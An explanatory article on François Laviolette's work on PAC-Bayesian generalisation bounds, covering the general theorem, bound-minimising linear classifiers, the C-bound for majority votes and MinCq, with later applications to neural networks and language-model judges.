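# François Laviolette's research on PAC-Bayesian guarantees for machine learning

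## What a PAC-Bayesian bound states and how Laviolette's group derived it

François Laviolette (1962–2021) was a mathematician and computer scientist at Université Laval in Québec City. Much of his research in machine learning concerned how far the errors a program makes on its training examples reveal the errors it will make on new ones. He and his colleagues approached this question through PAC-Bayesian bounds, which date from the late 1990s. Such a bound is an upper limit on a learned classifier's error rate on new examples. A user can compute it from the training data alone, and it holds with a stated confidence. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", and "Bayesian" refers to two weightings over classifiers, one from before the data arrive and one from afterwards.

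Laviolette came to the subject from graph theory. *François Laviolette*, a tribute from Canada's computer science association, CS-Can/Info-Can, credits him with solving Paul Erdős's 60-year-old problem on decomposing infinite graphs. He taught at a Montréal college for eleven years before joining Laval's computer science department in 2002, where he turned to machine learning. His main co-authors were Mario Marchand, a physicist by training who arrived from the University of Ottawa in 2003, Pascal Germain, whose doctorate Laviolette and Marchand supervised, and Alexandre Lacasse. Learning theorists had usually designed an algorithm first and looked for a guarantee afterwards, and the Laval group wanted to reverse that order. In *PAC-Bayesian Machine Learning*, the abstract of a talk, Marchand described their plan to derive a bound that depends only on the available data, then build a learner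 that searches for the predictor with the lowest bound.

### Why training errors mislead

The setting is binary classification. An example is an input x with a label y, either −1 or +1, and a classifier h assigns a label to every input. Its true risk R(h) is the probability that it misclassifies a new example. Its training risk Rₛ(h) is the fraction of the m examples in the training set S that it misclassifies. The i.i.d. assumption links the two risks. It states that training and future examples come independently from one fixed distribution, which can be unknown.

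For a classifier chosen before seeing the data, the training risk is usually close to the true risk. Alquier (2021) derives the standard bound in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk exceeds the training risk by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is about 0.039 for m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

A learner, however, picks its classifier based on how it did on those examples, and among enough useless classifiers, one will fit them by luck. If the learner has M candidates, a union bound restores the guarantee by adding up their M separate chances of failure, which changes ln(1/δ) to ln(M/δ). But there are infinitely many linear classifiers with real-valued weights, so this method gives no guarantee for them. PAC-Bayesian theory, which Alquier introduces as a generalisation of the union bound, replaces ln M with a different quantity.

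### Weights on voters

The learner assigns weights to a set of classifiers, called voters, rather than choosing just one. The prior P is the weighting fixed before anyone sees the data used in the bound, and the posterior Q is the weighting the learner chooses after seeing them. The KL divergence, KL(Q||P), measures how far Q has moved from P. It is the Q-weighted average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)), and it equals zero only if the two weightings are the same. If P spreads its weight equally over M voters and Q puts all its weight on one of them, then KL(Q||P) = ln M, so the ln M term in the union bound is a special case.

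The guarantee holds for any prior, even a wrong one, but a bad prior makes KL(Q||P) large and the bound loose. This was the original attraction for McAllester, who wanted algorithms that could use an informed guess about the problem and still have a guarantee if the guess was wrong (*Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, 1999).

There are two ways to make predictions from Q. The Gibbs classifier G draws one voter at random according to Q for each prediction, so it may label the same input differently on two occasions. Its true risk R(G), the Gibbs risk, is the Q-weighted average of the voters' true risks. The majority vote B is deterministic and outputs the label whose voters have more total weight under Q. The classical theorems bound the Gibbs risk, although users mostly want the majority vote.

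A short argument connects them. Suppose the vote errs on some example. Then voters with at least half the weight err on it, so the Gibbs classifier errs there with probability at least 1/2, and twice that probability is at least 1. Where the vote is correct, its error is 0 and there is nothing to prove. Averaging over all examples gives

R(B) ≤ 2R(G).

The factor of two can make the bound very loose. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, describe the extreme case, in which voters with slightly less than half the total weight err on every example. The Gibbs risk is then almost 1/2, so the inequality only shows that the vote's risk is below 1, even though the vote never errs. The group's C-bound addresses such cases. John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor had shown that the factor shrinks almost to 1 in more favourable cases.

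### The general theorem and its proof

By 2009, there were PAC-Bayesian bounds by McAllester, by Langford and Matthias Seeger, whose bound was tighter than McAllester's, and by Olivier Catoni. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), including Laviolette and Marchand, derived all three from a single result, Theorem 2.1. Laviolette (2010) introduced this theorem in his lecture slides, *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, as "A PAC-Bayes bound to rule them all!"

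The theorem leaves open how to measure the gap between a training risk q and a true risk p. Any convex function D(q, p) will do. For a given training set S, let A(S) be the P-weighted average, over the voters, of exp[m·D(Rₛ(h), R(h))]. This number is large if many voters have training risks far from their true risks. Let Ā be the expected value of A(S) over all training sets of size m. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every posterior Q satisfies

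D(Rₛ(G), R(G)) ≤ (1/m) · [KL(Q||P) + ln(Ā/δ)].

The proof is short. It starts from Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. A(S) is never negative, so with probability at least 1 − δ the training set satisfies

ln A(S) ≤ ln(Ā/δ).

Q has not appeared yet. To bring it in, multiply and divide each term of A(S) by Q(h). The P-weighted average of exp[m·D] turns into the Q-weighted average of (P(h)/Q(h))·exp[m·D]. (If Q gives no weight to some voters, their terms drop out and the new average can only be smaller, which does no harm here.)

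Next comes Jensen's inequality, in the form that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Inside the logarithm the product splits into a sum. The ratio P(h)/Q(h) contributes −KL(Q||P), and so

ln A(S) ≥ m · [Q-weighted average of D(Rₛ(h), R(h))] − KL(Q||P).

Because D is convex, a second application of Jensen's inequality shows that the average of D over the voters is at least D evaluated at the averages, Rₛ(G) and R(G). Combining this with the Markov step and dividing by m gives the theorem.

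The result covers every posterior Q at once because the only probabilistic step, Markov's inequality, involves just the training set S and the prior P. When the inequality holds for S, the rest is algebra that works for any Q, including one that a learner tuned on S to minimise the bound. Without this property, algorithms that minimise the bound would invalidate their own guarantee. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013, revised from a 2004 note) also identifies the Markov step as the one where the proof loses the most tightness.

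### From the theorem to a computable bound

As it stands the theorem yields no number, because Ā contains the unknown true risks. The way out is a good choice of D. Take

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability q and the other with probability p. Then reverse the order of averaging in Ā: hold one voter fixed, average over training sets, and only afterwards average over voters. For a fixed voter and i.i.d. examples, the number of training errors k follows a binomial distribution, whose formula contains the factor R(h)^k · (1 − R(h))^(m−k). The same factor stands in the denominator of exp[m·kl(k/m, R(h))]. The two cancel, and the unknown risk disappears. What remains is the same for every voter:

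ξ(m) = the sum over k = 0, …, m of (m choose k) · (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k).

Maurer's inequalities place ξ(m) between √m and 2√m, apart from a few very small values of m that the Laval group checked by computer. The result is the Langford–Seeger form of the bound:

kl(Rₛ(G), R(G)) ≤ (1/m) · [KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)].

Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) has m + 1 where the Laval bound has ξ(m), which makes the Laval bound slightly tighter.

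Choosing D(q, p) = 2(q − p)² leads to McAllester's form. Pinsker's inequality states that 2(q − p)² never exceeds kl(q, p), so the same ξ(m) serves again, and solving for the Gibbs risk gives

R(G) ≤ Rₛ(G) + √([KL(Q||P) + ln(ξ(m)/δ)] / (2m)).

This is easier to read but never tighter. If D is linear in the training risk, the result is the bound Catoni had published in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007). Its simple form makes it convenient for a learning algorithm to minimise.

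The reversal of averages is also why the prior must not depend on the data in the bound. If P changed with S, no voter could be held fixed while the training sets vary, and the binomial formula would not apply. For example, a classifier that memorises 1,000 training examples and guesses on everything else has a training risk of 0. If a learner could put the whole prior on that classifier after training, Q would equal P and the KL term would vanish. The formula would then certify an error rate below 1%, even though the classifier does no better than a coin toss on new inputs. A learner can still use data to shape the prior if the bound is computed on other examples.

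In his slides, Laviolette places the i.i.d. assumption at the same point. The general theorem holds without it, but the binomial step requires it, and the value of ξ(m) depends on that step.

Researchers still use the theorem. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) starts from it to derive new bounds on votes, and *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) builds on the kl form, with 2√m in place of ξ(m).

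### A worked example

Suppose a learner has m = 1,000 training examples and arrives at a posterior with a training Gibbs risk of 0.05 and KL(Q||P) = 20. For scale, 20 is about what it costs to single out one voter from 485 million with equal prior weights. Set δ = 0.05 and replace ξ(m) by its upper limit 2√m, about 63.2. Then ln(63.2/0.05) is about 7.14, and the right-hand side of the kl form is

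(20 + 7.14)/1,000 ≈ 0.0271.

The kl form can't be solved for R(G) in closed form, so a computer searches for the largest p with kl(0.05, p) ≤ 0.0271, which is about 0.117. Doubling the unrounded value bounds the majority vote's risk at about 0.235. With the same inputs, the square-root form bounds the Gibbs risk at 0.05 + √(0.0271/2), or about 0.167. This is much higher than the kl bound because Pinsker's inequality is very loose when error rates are close to zero. The kl form also gives a lower bound of about 0.014 on the Gibbs risk. This lower bound doesn't apply to the majority vote, which may do much better than its members.

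Most of the 27.14 in the numerator comes from the KL term, so demanding more confidence loosens the bound only slightly. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the kl bound on the Gibbs risk from 0.117 to about 0.123. With 10,000 examples and everything else unchanged, the bound would fall to about 0.068. In practice the KL term usually changes too, because the posterior depends on the data. Maurer notes that its divergence from the prior typically grows with the sample size.

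The guarantee is less useful when the voters are weaker. The 2015 paper by Germain and colleagues gives an example with the same m and δ, a KL divergence of only 5 and a training Gibbs risk of 0.30. The Gibbs risk is then at most 0.373 and the vote's risk at most 0.746, so the vote could still be worse than a coin toss.

### What the 95% refers to

The confidence level 1 − δ refers to the random draw of the training set. Suppose δ = 0.05 and 1,000 laboratories each collect their own 1,000 examples from the same source, agree on a prior in advance, and choose whatever posteriors they like. On average, at most 50 of them will get a bound that fails. A laboratory that tries many posteriors and reports the one with the lowest bound still has 95% confidence, because the theorem covers all posteriors at once. If it tries many priors, however, it has to divide δ among them.

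For one laboratory with one data set, the bound either holds or it doesn't, and the theorem assigns no probability to that particular case. Nor does it make any single prediction 95% certain. The figure of 0.235 limits an average over all the inputs that the source produces. If one input in ten belongs to some unusual type, a vote could err on every input of that type and on no others, and its true risk of 0.10 would still be well below 0.235. The figure of 0.117 limits an average over the voters as well as the inputs. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) points out that classical bounds in general limit the expected risk of a classifier drawn at random, and that an individual voter with little weight can be far worse.

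## Linear classifiers trained to minimise their own error bound

In 2009, Germain and colleagues built a learner that minimises its own bound. They chose linear classifiers, for which every quantity in the bound has an exact formula. A linear classifier h_w multiplies each feature of an input x by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total, w·x.

### Gaussian weights around a single classifier

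Every possible weight vector is a voter. Building on work by Langford and Shawe-Taylor, the group made the prior and the posterior spherical Gaussians, bell curves with variance 1 in every direction. The prior is centred at w₀ and the posterior at w, and the learner chooses only w.

With this choice, the majority vote is the linear classifier h_w. Each voter w + u has a mirror image w − u with the same weight. When the two disagree about an input, their votes cancel out, and when they agree, h_w agrees with them, because w·x is the average of their scores. The true risk of h_w is therefore at most twice the Gibbs risk.

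The KL divergence becomes ½‖w − w₀‖², half the squared distance between the two centres. The Gibbs risk is almost as simple. After division by the length of x, a random voter's total is a normal variable with mean w·x/‖x‖ and variance 1. The voter therefore errs on an example (x, y) with probability

Φ(y·(w·x)/‖x‖),

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a. This probability is 0.5 for an example on the boundary, 0.16 for one that lies one unit inside the correct side, and 0.98 for one that lies two units into the wrong side. Its average over the training examples is the training Gibbs risk. Unlike the error count of h_w, which jumps in steps, this average changes smoothly with w, so gradient descent can lower it.

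The length of w also affects the bound, even though it has no effect on what h_w predicts. The table shows how the kl form of the bound, with δ = 0.05, changes as w gets longer in a hypothetical case with 1,000 training examples and a prior centred at zero. In this case, w points in a fixed direction that puts every example on the correct side by 0.1 for each unit of w's length.

| Length of w | Training Gibbs risk | KL divergence | Bound on the Gibbs risk |
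|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.159 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 450 | 0.37 |

A longer w makes the voters more unanimous, but the KL term grows with the square of the length.

### Catoni's form and the support vector machine

The kl form gives its limit on the Gibbs risk only implicitly. Catoni's form is explicit. For any constant C > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

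R(G) ≤ [1 − exp(−C·Rₛ(G) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m)] / (1 − e^(−C)).

The bound follows from the general theorem with D(q, p) = −ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−C))) − C·q. For a fixed voter, the number of errors k is binomially distributed, and the average of exp(−C·k) is (1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−C)))^m. The first term of D contributes the reciprocal of that expression, so the product is 1 and no ξ(m) term remains.

The drawback is that the user has to choose C, and a poor choice loosens the bound. In the example from the previous section (m = 1,000, training Gibbs risk 0.05, KL 20), C = 1 gives a bound of 0.111, slightly better than the 0.117 of the kl form, while C = 5 gives 0.241. To pick the best C after seeing the data, the user must divide δ among the candidates.

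The right-hand side depends on Q only through C·Rₛ(G) + KL(Q||P)/m, and it rises with that sum. For a fixed C, minimising the bound therefore means minimising

C·m·Rₛ(G) + KL(Q||P).

If Q can be any distribution at all, the solution has a known formula: each voter's weight is proportional to P(h)·exp(−C·m·Rₛ(h)). But predicting with that Q requires random sampling whose precision is hard to control, which is why the group kept to Gaussians. With the prior centred at zero, the objective is then

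C · Σ Φ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ)/‖xᵢ‖) + ½‖w‖².

This is very close to the objective of the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin between the classes:

C · Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ)) + ½‖w‖².

The SVM and the PAC-Bayesian objective have the same penalty on the length of w, so the SVM's penalty can also be read as the divergence from a prior centred at zero. They differ in the loss. The SVM's hinge loss is convex, so its objective has no suboptimal local minima, but a badly misclassified example can dominate the sum. In the PAC-Bayesian objective no example can add more than C, but there may be several local minima, so the group restarted gradient descent from 10 or 100 random points. Germain and colleagues therefore describe the SVM as minimising a convex relaxation of their objective. Germain, Lacasse and colleagues derived ridge regression in a similar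 way in *From PAC-Bayes Bounds to KL Regularization*.

The SVM's objective relaxes the PAC-Bayesian one but is not an upper bound on it, because at a margin of 1 the hinge loss is 0 while the smooth loss is still 0.16. A guarantee for an SVM therefore requires computing the bound separately for the trained weight vector.

### Three ways to use the bound

The group built three learners, which they named PBGD1, PBGD2 and PBGD3 (for PAC-Bayesian gradient descent).

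PBGD1 centres the prior at zero and minimises the kl form on all the training data.

PBGD2 learns its prior from the first half of the training data. It minimises Catoni's objective on that half for seven values of C, from 1 to a million, and centres a candidate prior on each resulting weight vector. For each candidate, it then minimises the kl form on the second half, which was not used to learn the priors, with δ/7 in place of δ to account for the seven candidates. If the weight vector learned from the first half already points in roughly the right direction, the posterior can stay close to the prior, which keeps the KL term small. Ambroladze and colleagues had proposed learned priors in 2006 for tuning SVMs.

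PBGD3 centres the prior at zero and minimises Catoni's objective, but chooses C by ten-fold cross-validation, training repeatedly on nine tenths of the data and counting errors on the remaining tenth. The group computed the bound only after choosing C.

They compared the three with AdaBoost, a popular algorithm that builds a weighted vote by adding one simple rule at a time, on 19 data sets. All four learners used the same features, each of which compares one attribute with a threshold. Every bound used δ = 0.05. Each cell below gives the test error of the deterministic classifier, then the bound on the Gibbs risk.

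| Data set (training examples) | AdaBoost | PBGD1 | PBGD2 | PBGD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 1 vs 7 (500) | 0.013; 0.541 | 0.020; 0.184 | 0.015; 0.050 | 0.016; 0.233 |
| Mushroom (4,062) | 0.000; 0.200 | 0.046; 0.130 | 0.016; 0.030 | 0.002; 0.150 |
| Tic-tac-toe (479) | 0.357; 0.483 | 0.294; 0.462 | 0.207; 0.302 | 0.207; 0.474 |
| Sonar (104) | 0.231; 0.644 | 0.269; 0.579 | 0.173; 0.547 | 0.125; 0.622 |

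The second figure in each cell must be doubled to apply to the classifier a user would deploy. For PBGD2 on the digits 1 and 7, this guarantees a true risk of at most 0.100, compared with a test error of 0.015. AdaBoost's classifier does about as well on the test set, but its doubled bound is above 1 and therefore vacuous. PBGD2's doubled bound is also vacuous on Sonar, at 1.094, although its classifier gets 83% of the test examples right. PBGD2's doubled bound is below 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, on 12 of the 19 data sets, while AdaBoost's is below 0.5 on one.

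The comparison is a little unfair to AdaBoost, because the group computed its bound with a prior centred at zero but used a learned prior for PBGD2. Much of the gap may come from the priors rather than the classifiers.

### Does a better bound mean a better classifier?

PBGD2's error bound is smaller than PBGD1's on 18 of the 19 data sets, and its test error is lower on 14. Germain and colleagues took this as a sign that PBGD2's better bounds almost always come with smaller test errors. Compared with PBGD3, however, PBGD2 also has the smaller bound on 18 data sets, but its test error is higher on 14, lower on 2 and equal on 3.

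Different priors make both comparisons harder to interpret. PBGD1 and PBGD3 are easier to compare because the group computed their bounds with the same prior, data and δ. PBGD1's bound is lower on 18 of the 19 data sets and tied on the other, but PBGD3's test error is lower on 16, higher on 2 and tied on one. Only three of the differences in test error are statistically significant, and all three favour PBGD3. A 16-to-2 split would also be rare by chance, though the data sets aren't fully independent, as several share the same digits or letters.

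The clearest case comes from a second experiment, in which the learners used features based on distances between inputs. On the Tic-tac-toe dataset, PBGD1 had a Gibbs bound of 0.426 and a test error of 0.365. PBGD3 had a much lower test error, 0.077, even though its Gibbs bound was 0.548, which is vacuous when doubled because it exceeds 1.

So a learner that minimises the bound gets a good guarantee, but not necessarily the best classifier. The KL term grows with every move away from the prior, whether or not the move leads to overfitting. Ten years later, Germain, Laviolette and two co-authors acknowledged that minimising the kl form tends to give lower accuracy because it limits overfitting too conservatively. Cross-validation measures errors directly and allows w to move further from the prior.

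### The case for a held-out test set

A much simpler way to get a guarantee is to set some labelled examples aside, train on the rest, and count the errors on the held-out examples. Because the classifier is trained without those examples, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The bound is the largest true risk at which that many errors or fewer would occur with probability at least δ. This method needs no prior, KL term or doubling, and it applies directly to the deterministic classifier.

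A test-set bound is often tighter than a PAC-Bayesian bound. PBGD2 used 250 of its 500 digit images to learn a prior and the other 250 to compute its bound of 0.100. If a classifier trained on the first 250 made four errors on the other 250, an error rate close to PBGD2's, its test-set bound would be 0.036.

Germain and colleagues replied that their method needs no test set, which "opens the way" to using all the available data for training. Even in PBGD2, the second half of the data helps determine the final classifier as well as the bound. Not needing a test set could matter a lot with thirty examples, but it matters little with a million, where a few thousand are easy to spare.

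In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared PAC-Bayesian and test-set bounds on artificial one-dimensional problems with 30 to 60 examples each. For each type of bound, they trained neural networks on 80,000 such problems to turn a data set into a classifier with the lowest possible bound. The best PAC-Bayesian bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff test-set bound, a common approximation to the exact binomial bound. The exact binomial bound was the tightest, with 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing. But the classifiers with this bound had roughly twice the true risk of the PAC-Bayesian classifiers that used 40% of the data for the prior.

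Foong and colleagues also showed that part of the gap comes from the general theorem itself. For a fixed data set, no choice of D gives a tighter bound than Catoni's form with the best C for that data set. When the posterior equals the prior, this ideal bound equals the Chernoff test-set bound, which is looser than the binomial one. Closing that part of the gap would therefore require a different proof.

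### From one neuron to a network

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) had early success applying the same approach to neural networks. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, they minimised a PAC-Bayesian bound over networks with random weights. In *Dichotomize and Generalize* (2019), Letarte, Germain, Laviolette and colleagues extended the 2009 method to networks in which every neuron outputs −1 or +1. Each neuron is a linear classifier, so the earlier formulas apply to it.

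Such networks are hard to train by gradient descent because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights and averaging each neuron's output over it solves this. The average is 1 − 2Φ(w·x/‖x‖), a smooth S-shaped function much like those used in ordinary networks. For a hidden layer of d neurons, the average runs over all 2^d patterns of −1 and +1, each weighted by its probability. When d is too large to include every pattern, the algorithm, PBGNet, samples between 10 and 10,000 of them.

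For deeper networks, Letarte and colleagues unfolded the network into a tree in which every path from input to output has its own copy of the weights. The average can then be computed layer by layer, but the copies increase the KL term. With three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, any squared change to the first layer's weights counts 10,000 times in that term.

The bound limits the average error of the randomly perturbed networks. The deterministic classifier, which predicts the sign of their averaged output, has a true risk of at most twice that average. The guarantee doesn't cover a single binary network with the learned weights, as a referee noted in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Dichotomize and Generalize* (2019). For the digits 1 and 7, PBGNet had a test error of 0.007 and a bound of 0.040, or 0.080 after doubling. With a prior learned on half the data, the test error fell to 0.004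 and the doubled bound to 0.020. On Adult, a census data set, the learned prior gave a test error of 0.154 and a bound of 0.164, which guarantees only that the deterministic classifier's error is at most 0.328.

The trade-off from 2009 also reappeared, with an ordinary network without a guarantee having a lower test error than PBGNet on all six data sets. A learned prior mostly closed the gap. PBGNet's error was then lower than the ordinary network's on two data sets, higher on three and equal on one.

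### Bounds for standard networks and language models

Few practitioners want to deploy an average over noisy networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound the true risk of a single deterministic network trained by any method. They train a second network that is easier to certify, then measure how often the two disagree on unlabelled data kept out of training. The first network can err only where the second errs or the two disagree, so its true risk is at most the sum of the probabilities of those two events.

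On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their target network had a test error of 5.8%. Using a PAC-Bayesian second network gave a bound of 28.1% on the target network's true risk, at 99% confidence. The prior came from training on 60 or 70% of the data, and the posterior stayed very close to it, with a KL divergence of only 1.62. The tightest bound, 17.4%, was a test-set bound from a second network trained on a random subset of the data and certified on the rest.

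PAC-Bayesian bounds for language models usually base the prior on compressed file size instead of a Gaussian. A model that compresses to L bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−L), and a posterior with all its weight on that model has a KL divergence of about L·ln 2. With only one voter, the bound applies to the deployed model without doubling. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, applied this to models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. They started from existing judges and counted only the bits of the fine-tuning, which they compressed to as little as 80 bits before coding overhead. Their bound limits the share of wrong verdicts on responses from one fixed generator. With about 300,000 training examples, it was between 0.169 and 0.226 for five judges, against test errors of 0.162 to 0.213. With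 only 792 examples, it was between 0.360 and 0.395.

LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, gave more accurate judges on the larger data set, with test errors of 0.140 to 0.146. But encoding their fine-tuning took 0.8 to 28 million bits, and every bound was vacuous. A test set would give these judges a tighter bound. If 30,000 of the 300,000 examples were set aside and a judge erred on 14.6% of them, even a simple test-set bound would limit its true risk to 0.153 at 95% confidence, which is lower than all five of the compressed judges' bounds.

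Lamb and colleagues answer that a test-set bound depends only on the number of examples and errors, so it can't show which features of a model help it generalise. They found that shorter fine-tuning descriptions were associated with tighter bounds in almost every comparison. This is weak evidence about generalisation itself, because the description length is a term in the bound. The standard LoRA judges also had the lowest errors despite having the longest descriptions.

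Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid some of this loss of accuracy. They first train a large set of weights freely, then train a compact student to imitate the result, and only the student's few compressed weights enter the bound. They guarantee a lower limit on the student's average accuracy over new prompts and the randomness in its answers. For a model with four billion parameters, this limit was within 6 to 11% of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

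## Majority votes whose members correct each other's errors

Many successful learning methods combine voters that are weak on their own. AdaBoost often uses single-threshold rules called decision stumps, and bagging trains each voter on a different random resample of the data. With such voters, the guarantee that the vote's error is at most twice the voters' average error is uninformative, even when the vote is excellent. In 2006, Lacasse, Laviolette and colleagues noted in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for the Risk of the Majority Vote* that PAC-Bayesian theory did not yet capture when voters compensate for each other's errors. They proposed a bound that also depends on how much the voters' errors overlap.

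### The margin and the C-bound

The margin of a vote on an example is the total weight of the voters that get it right minus the total weight of those that get it wrong. The margin runs from −1 to 1, and the vote errs when the margin is zero or negative (if ties count as errors). If voters with total weight W err on the example, the margin is M = 1 − 2W.

The Gibbs risk R is the average of W over all examples, so the mean margin, or first moment, is 1 − 2R. The margin's second moment is the average of M². Two voters drawn independently from Q disagree about an example with probability 2W(1 − W), which equals (1 − M²)/2. The disagreement d is the average of this probability over all examples, so the second moment is 1 − 2d.

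The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. For a quantity with mean μ and variance V, the probability of a value of μ − a or less is at most V/(V + a²), for any a > 0. Let the quantity be the margin and set a = μ, which requires a positive mean margin and therefore R < 1/2. The inequality then limits the probability that the margin is zero or negative, which is the vote's true risk. Since V + μ² is the second moment,

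R(B) ≤ V/(V + μ²) = 1 − (1 − 2R)²/(1 − 2d).

The C-bound limits the majority vote's risk using both the Gibbs risk R and the voters' expected disagreement d. When R = 0.4, the simpler bound of twice the Gibbs risk is 0.8 whatever the disagreement. The C-bound is also 0.8 when d = 0.40, but it falls to 0.6 when d = 0.45 and to 0.2 when d = 0.475. At the largest disagreement possible for this Gibbs risk, d = 0.48, voters with exactly 40% of the weight err on every example, so the majority vote is always right and the C-bound is 0.

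Disagreement helps only if the Gibbs risk R stays the same. R equals the joint error, which is the probability that two random voters both err, plus half the disagreement d. At a fixed R, more disagreement therefore means fewer shared errors. Adding voters that guess at random would raise d, but it would raise R too. Germain and colleagues proved that the C-bound is tighter than the factor-of-two bound, 2R, exactly when d exceeds R. With R = 0.4 and d = 0.30, for example, the C-bound is 0.9 and the factor-of-two bound is 0.8.

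When d is at least R, no bound that uses only these two numbers can be tighter. With R = 0.4 and d = 0.45 again, the voters could be tied on 60% of the examples and split three to one in favour of the right answer on the rest. This gives the required averages, and the vote's risk, counting ties as errors, is exactly 0.6.

The C-bound can be very small when there are many independent voters. If 1,000 equally weighted voters each err 40% of the time, independently, the bound is at most 0.025. This is an ideal case, because voters trained on the same data usually share many of their errors.

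### Estimating the C-bound from data

The C-bound depends on the true values of R and d, which the learner doesn't know. The kl form of the PAC-Bayesian bound gives an upper limit on R. For d, Lacasse and colleagues treated each pair of voters as a single voter and counted a disagreement between its members as an error. Under both the prior and the posterior, a pair's weight is the product of its members' weights, so the KL divergence doubles. The same bound then gives a lower limit on d. Whether two voters disagree doesn't depend on the correct label, so a learner can also estimate d from unlabelled examples, which are often much easier to obtain.

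Estimating the Gibbs risk R and the disagreement d from data makes the C-bound much looser. In the earlier example, with 1,000 training examples, a KL divergence of 5 and a training Gibbs risk of 0.30, the factor of two gave a bound of 0.746. If the training disagreement is 0.40, the C-bound computed on the training data is 0.20. But at 95% confidence, R could be as high as 0.375 and d as low as 0.312, which gives a C-bound of 0.834, worse than the factor of two. With enough unlabelled data to fix d at 0.40, the C-bound would be 0.69.

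A better method limits both quantities together. On any example, two voters are both right, both wrong (a joint error) or in disagreement. Lacasse and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for these three outcomes, and a computer then searches for the worst combination of joint error and disagreement compatible with the data. In this example, Germain and colleagues obtained 0.679, or 0.660 with a further limit on the joint error.

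The loss is worse for boosted votes, because their disagreement d tends to be just under 1/2. The denominator 1 − 2d is then close to zero, which magnifies small errors in the estimates. When the group ran AdaBoost on half of a data set of 8,124 mushrooms, all the guarantees deteriorated after the eighth round, although the C-bound itself kept falling. Lacasse and colleagues argued that this is hard to avoid, because any guarantee on the C-bound also implies a limit on the Gibbs risk. On the mushroom data, their best guarantee already implied a limit about 0.5% below the one from the standard theorem, so a much better guarantee seemed unlikely.

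### Deciding when to stop boosting

The C-bound is more useful as an indicator of the majority vote's risk, without a guarantee. In tests with AdaBoost on several data sets, its value on held-out data was almost linearly related to the vote's risk. Neither the Gibbs risk nor the variance of the margin was clearly related to the vote's risk.

Germain and colleagues then used the C-bound to decide how many rounds of boosting to keep. They ran AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds on 17 data sets, each with at most 400 training examples, and kept the vote with the lowest C-bound on the training data. They compared its test error with that of the votes chosen by four other rules. The percentages below are estimates of the probability that the C-bound is the better rule on tasks of this kind. The p-values come from a sign test, which only counts wins and losses.

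| Alternative rule | Probability that the C-bound is better | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest training risk | 91% | 0.05 |
| Lowest risk on a validation set (10% of the data) | 86% | 0.23 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 57% | 0.60 |
| Keep all 1,000 rounds | 90% | 0.02 |

The validation set had at most 40 examples, which made its results erratic. In telling the letters D and O apart, it stopped AdaBoost after a single round, with a test error of 0.143 against 0.041 for the C-bound. On a credit data set, the validation set did better than the C-bound, with a test error of 0.156 against 0.187. Cross-validation was about as good as the C-bound, with a lower test error on seven data sets and a higher one on six. The C-bound's practical advantage over cross-validation is that it needs only one training run.

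### MinCq

In 2011, Laviolette, Marchand and Jean-Francis Roy introduced MinCq, an algorithm that searches for the vote with the lowest C-bound on the training data. The group had first tried to minimise their PAC-Bayesian guarantees on the C-bound, as they had done for linear classifiers, but this failed because the KL term outweighed the C-bound. Minimising the C-bound without restriction also failed, because it overfitted and tended to push both moments of the margin towards zero, which makes their ratio numerically unstable.

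MinCq avoids these problems in four steps.

1. It adds the negation of every voter to the set, so that n voters become 2n. Each voter and its negation must share a total weight of exactly 1/n. This doesn't exclude any majority vote, because opposite voters cancel out and only the difference between their weights matters.

2. It fixes the mean margin on the training data at a value μ chosen by cross-validation. Mixing Q with uniform weights shrinks every margin by the same factor, which changes neither the vote's predictions nor its C-bound. Any vote with a mean margin above μ can therefore be rescaled to have a mean margin of exactly μ.

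3. It minimises the second moment. With the first moment fixed, this is the same as minimising the C-bound. The second moment is a quadratic function of the weights, whose coefficients record how often each pair of voters agrees on the training data. The condition on the mean margin is linear, and each weight must lie between 0 and 1/n. This is a convex quadratic program with n variables, which standard software can solve without getting stuck in local minima.

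4. It outputs the weighted vote, in which voter i has a net weight of 2qᵢ − 1/n, where qᵢ is the solution for that voter. A negative net weight means that MinCq uses the voter's negation.

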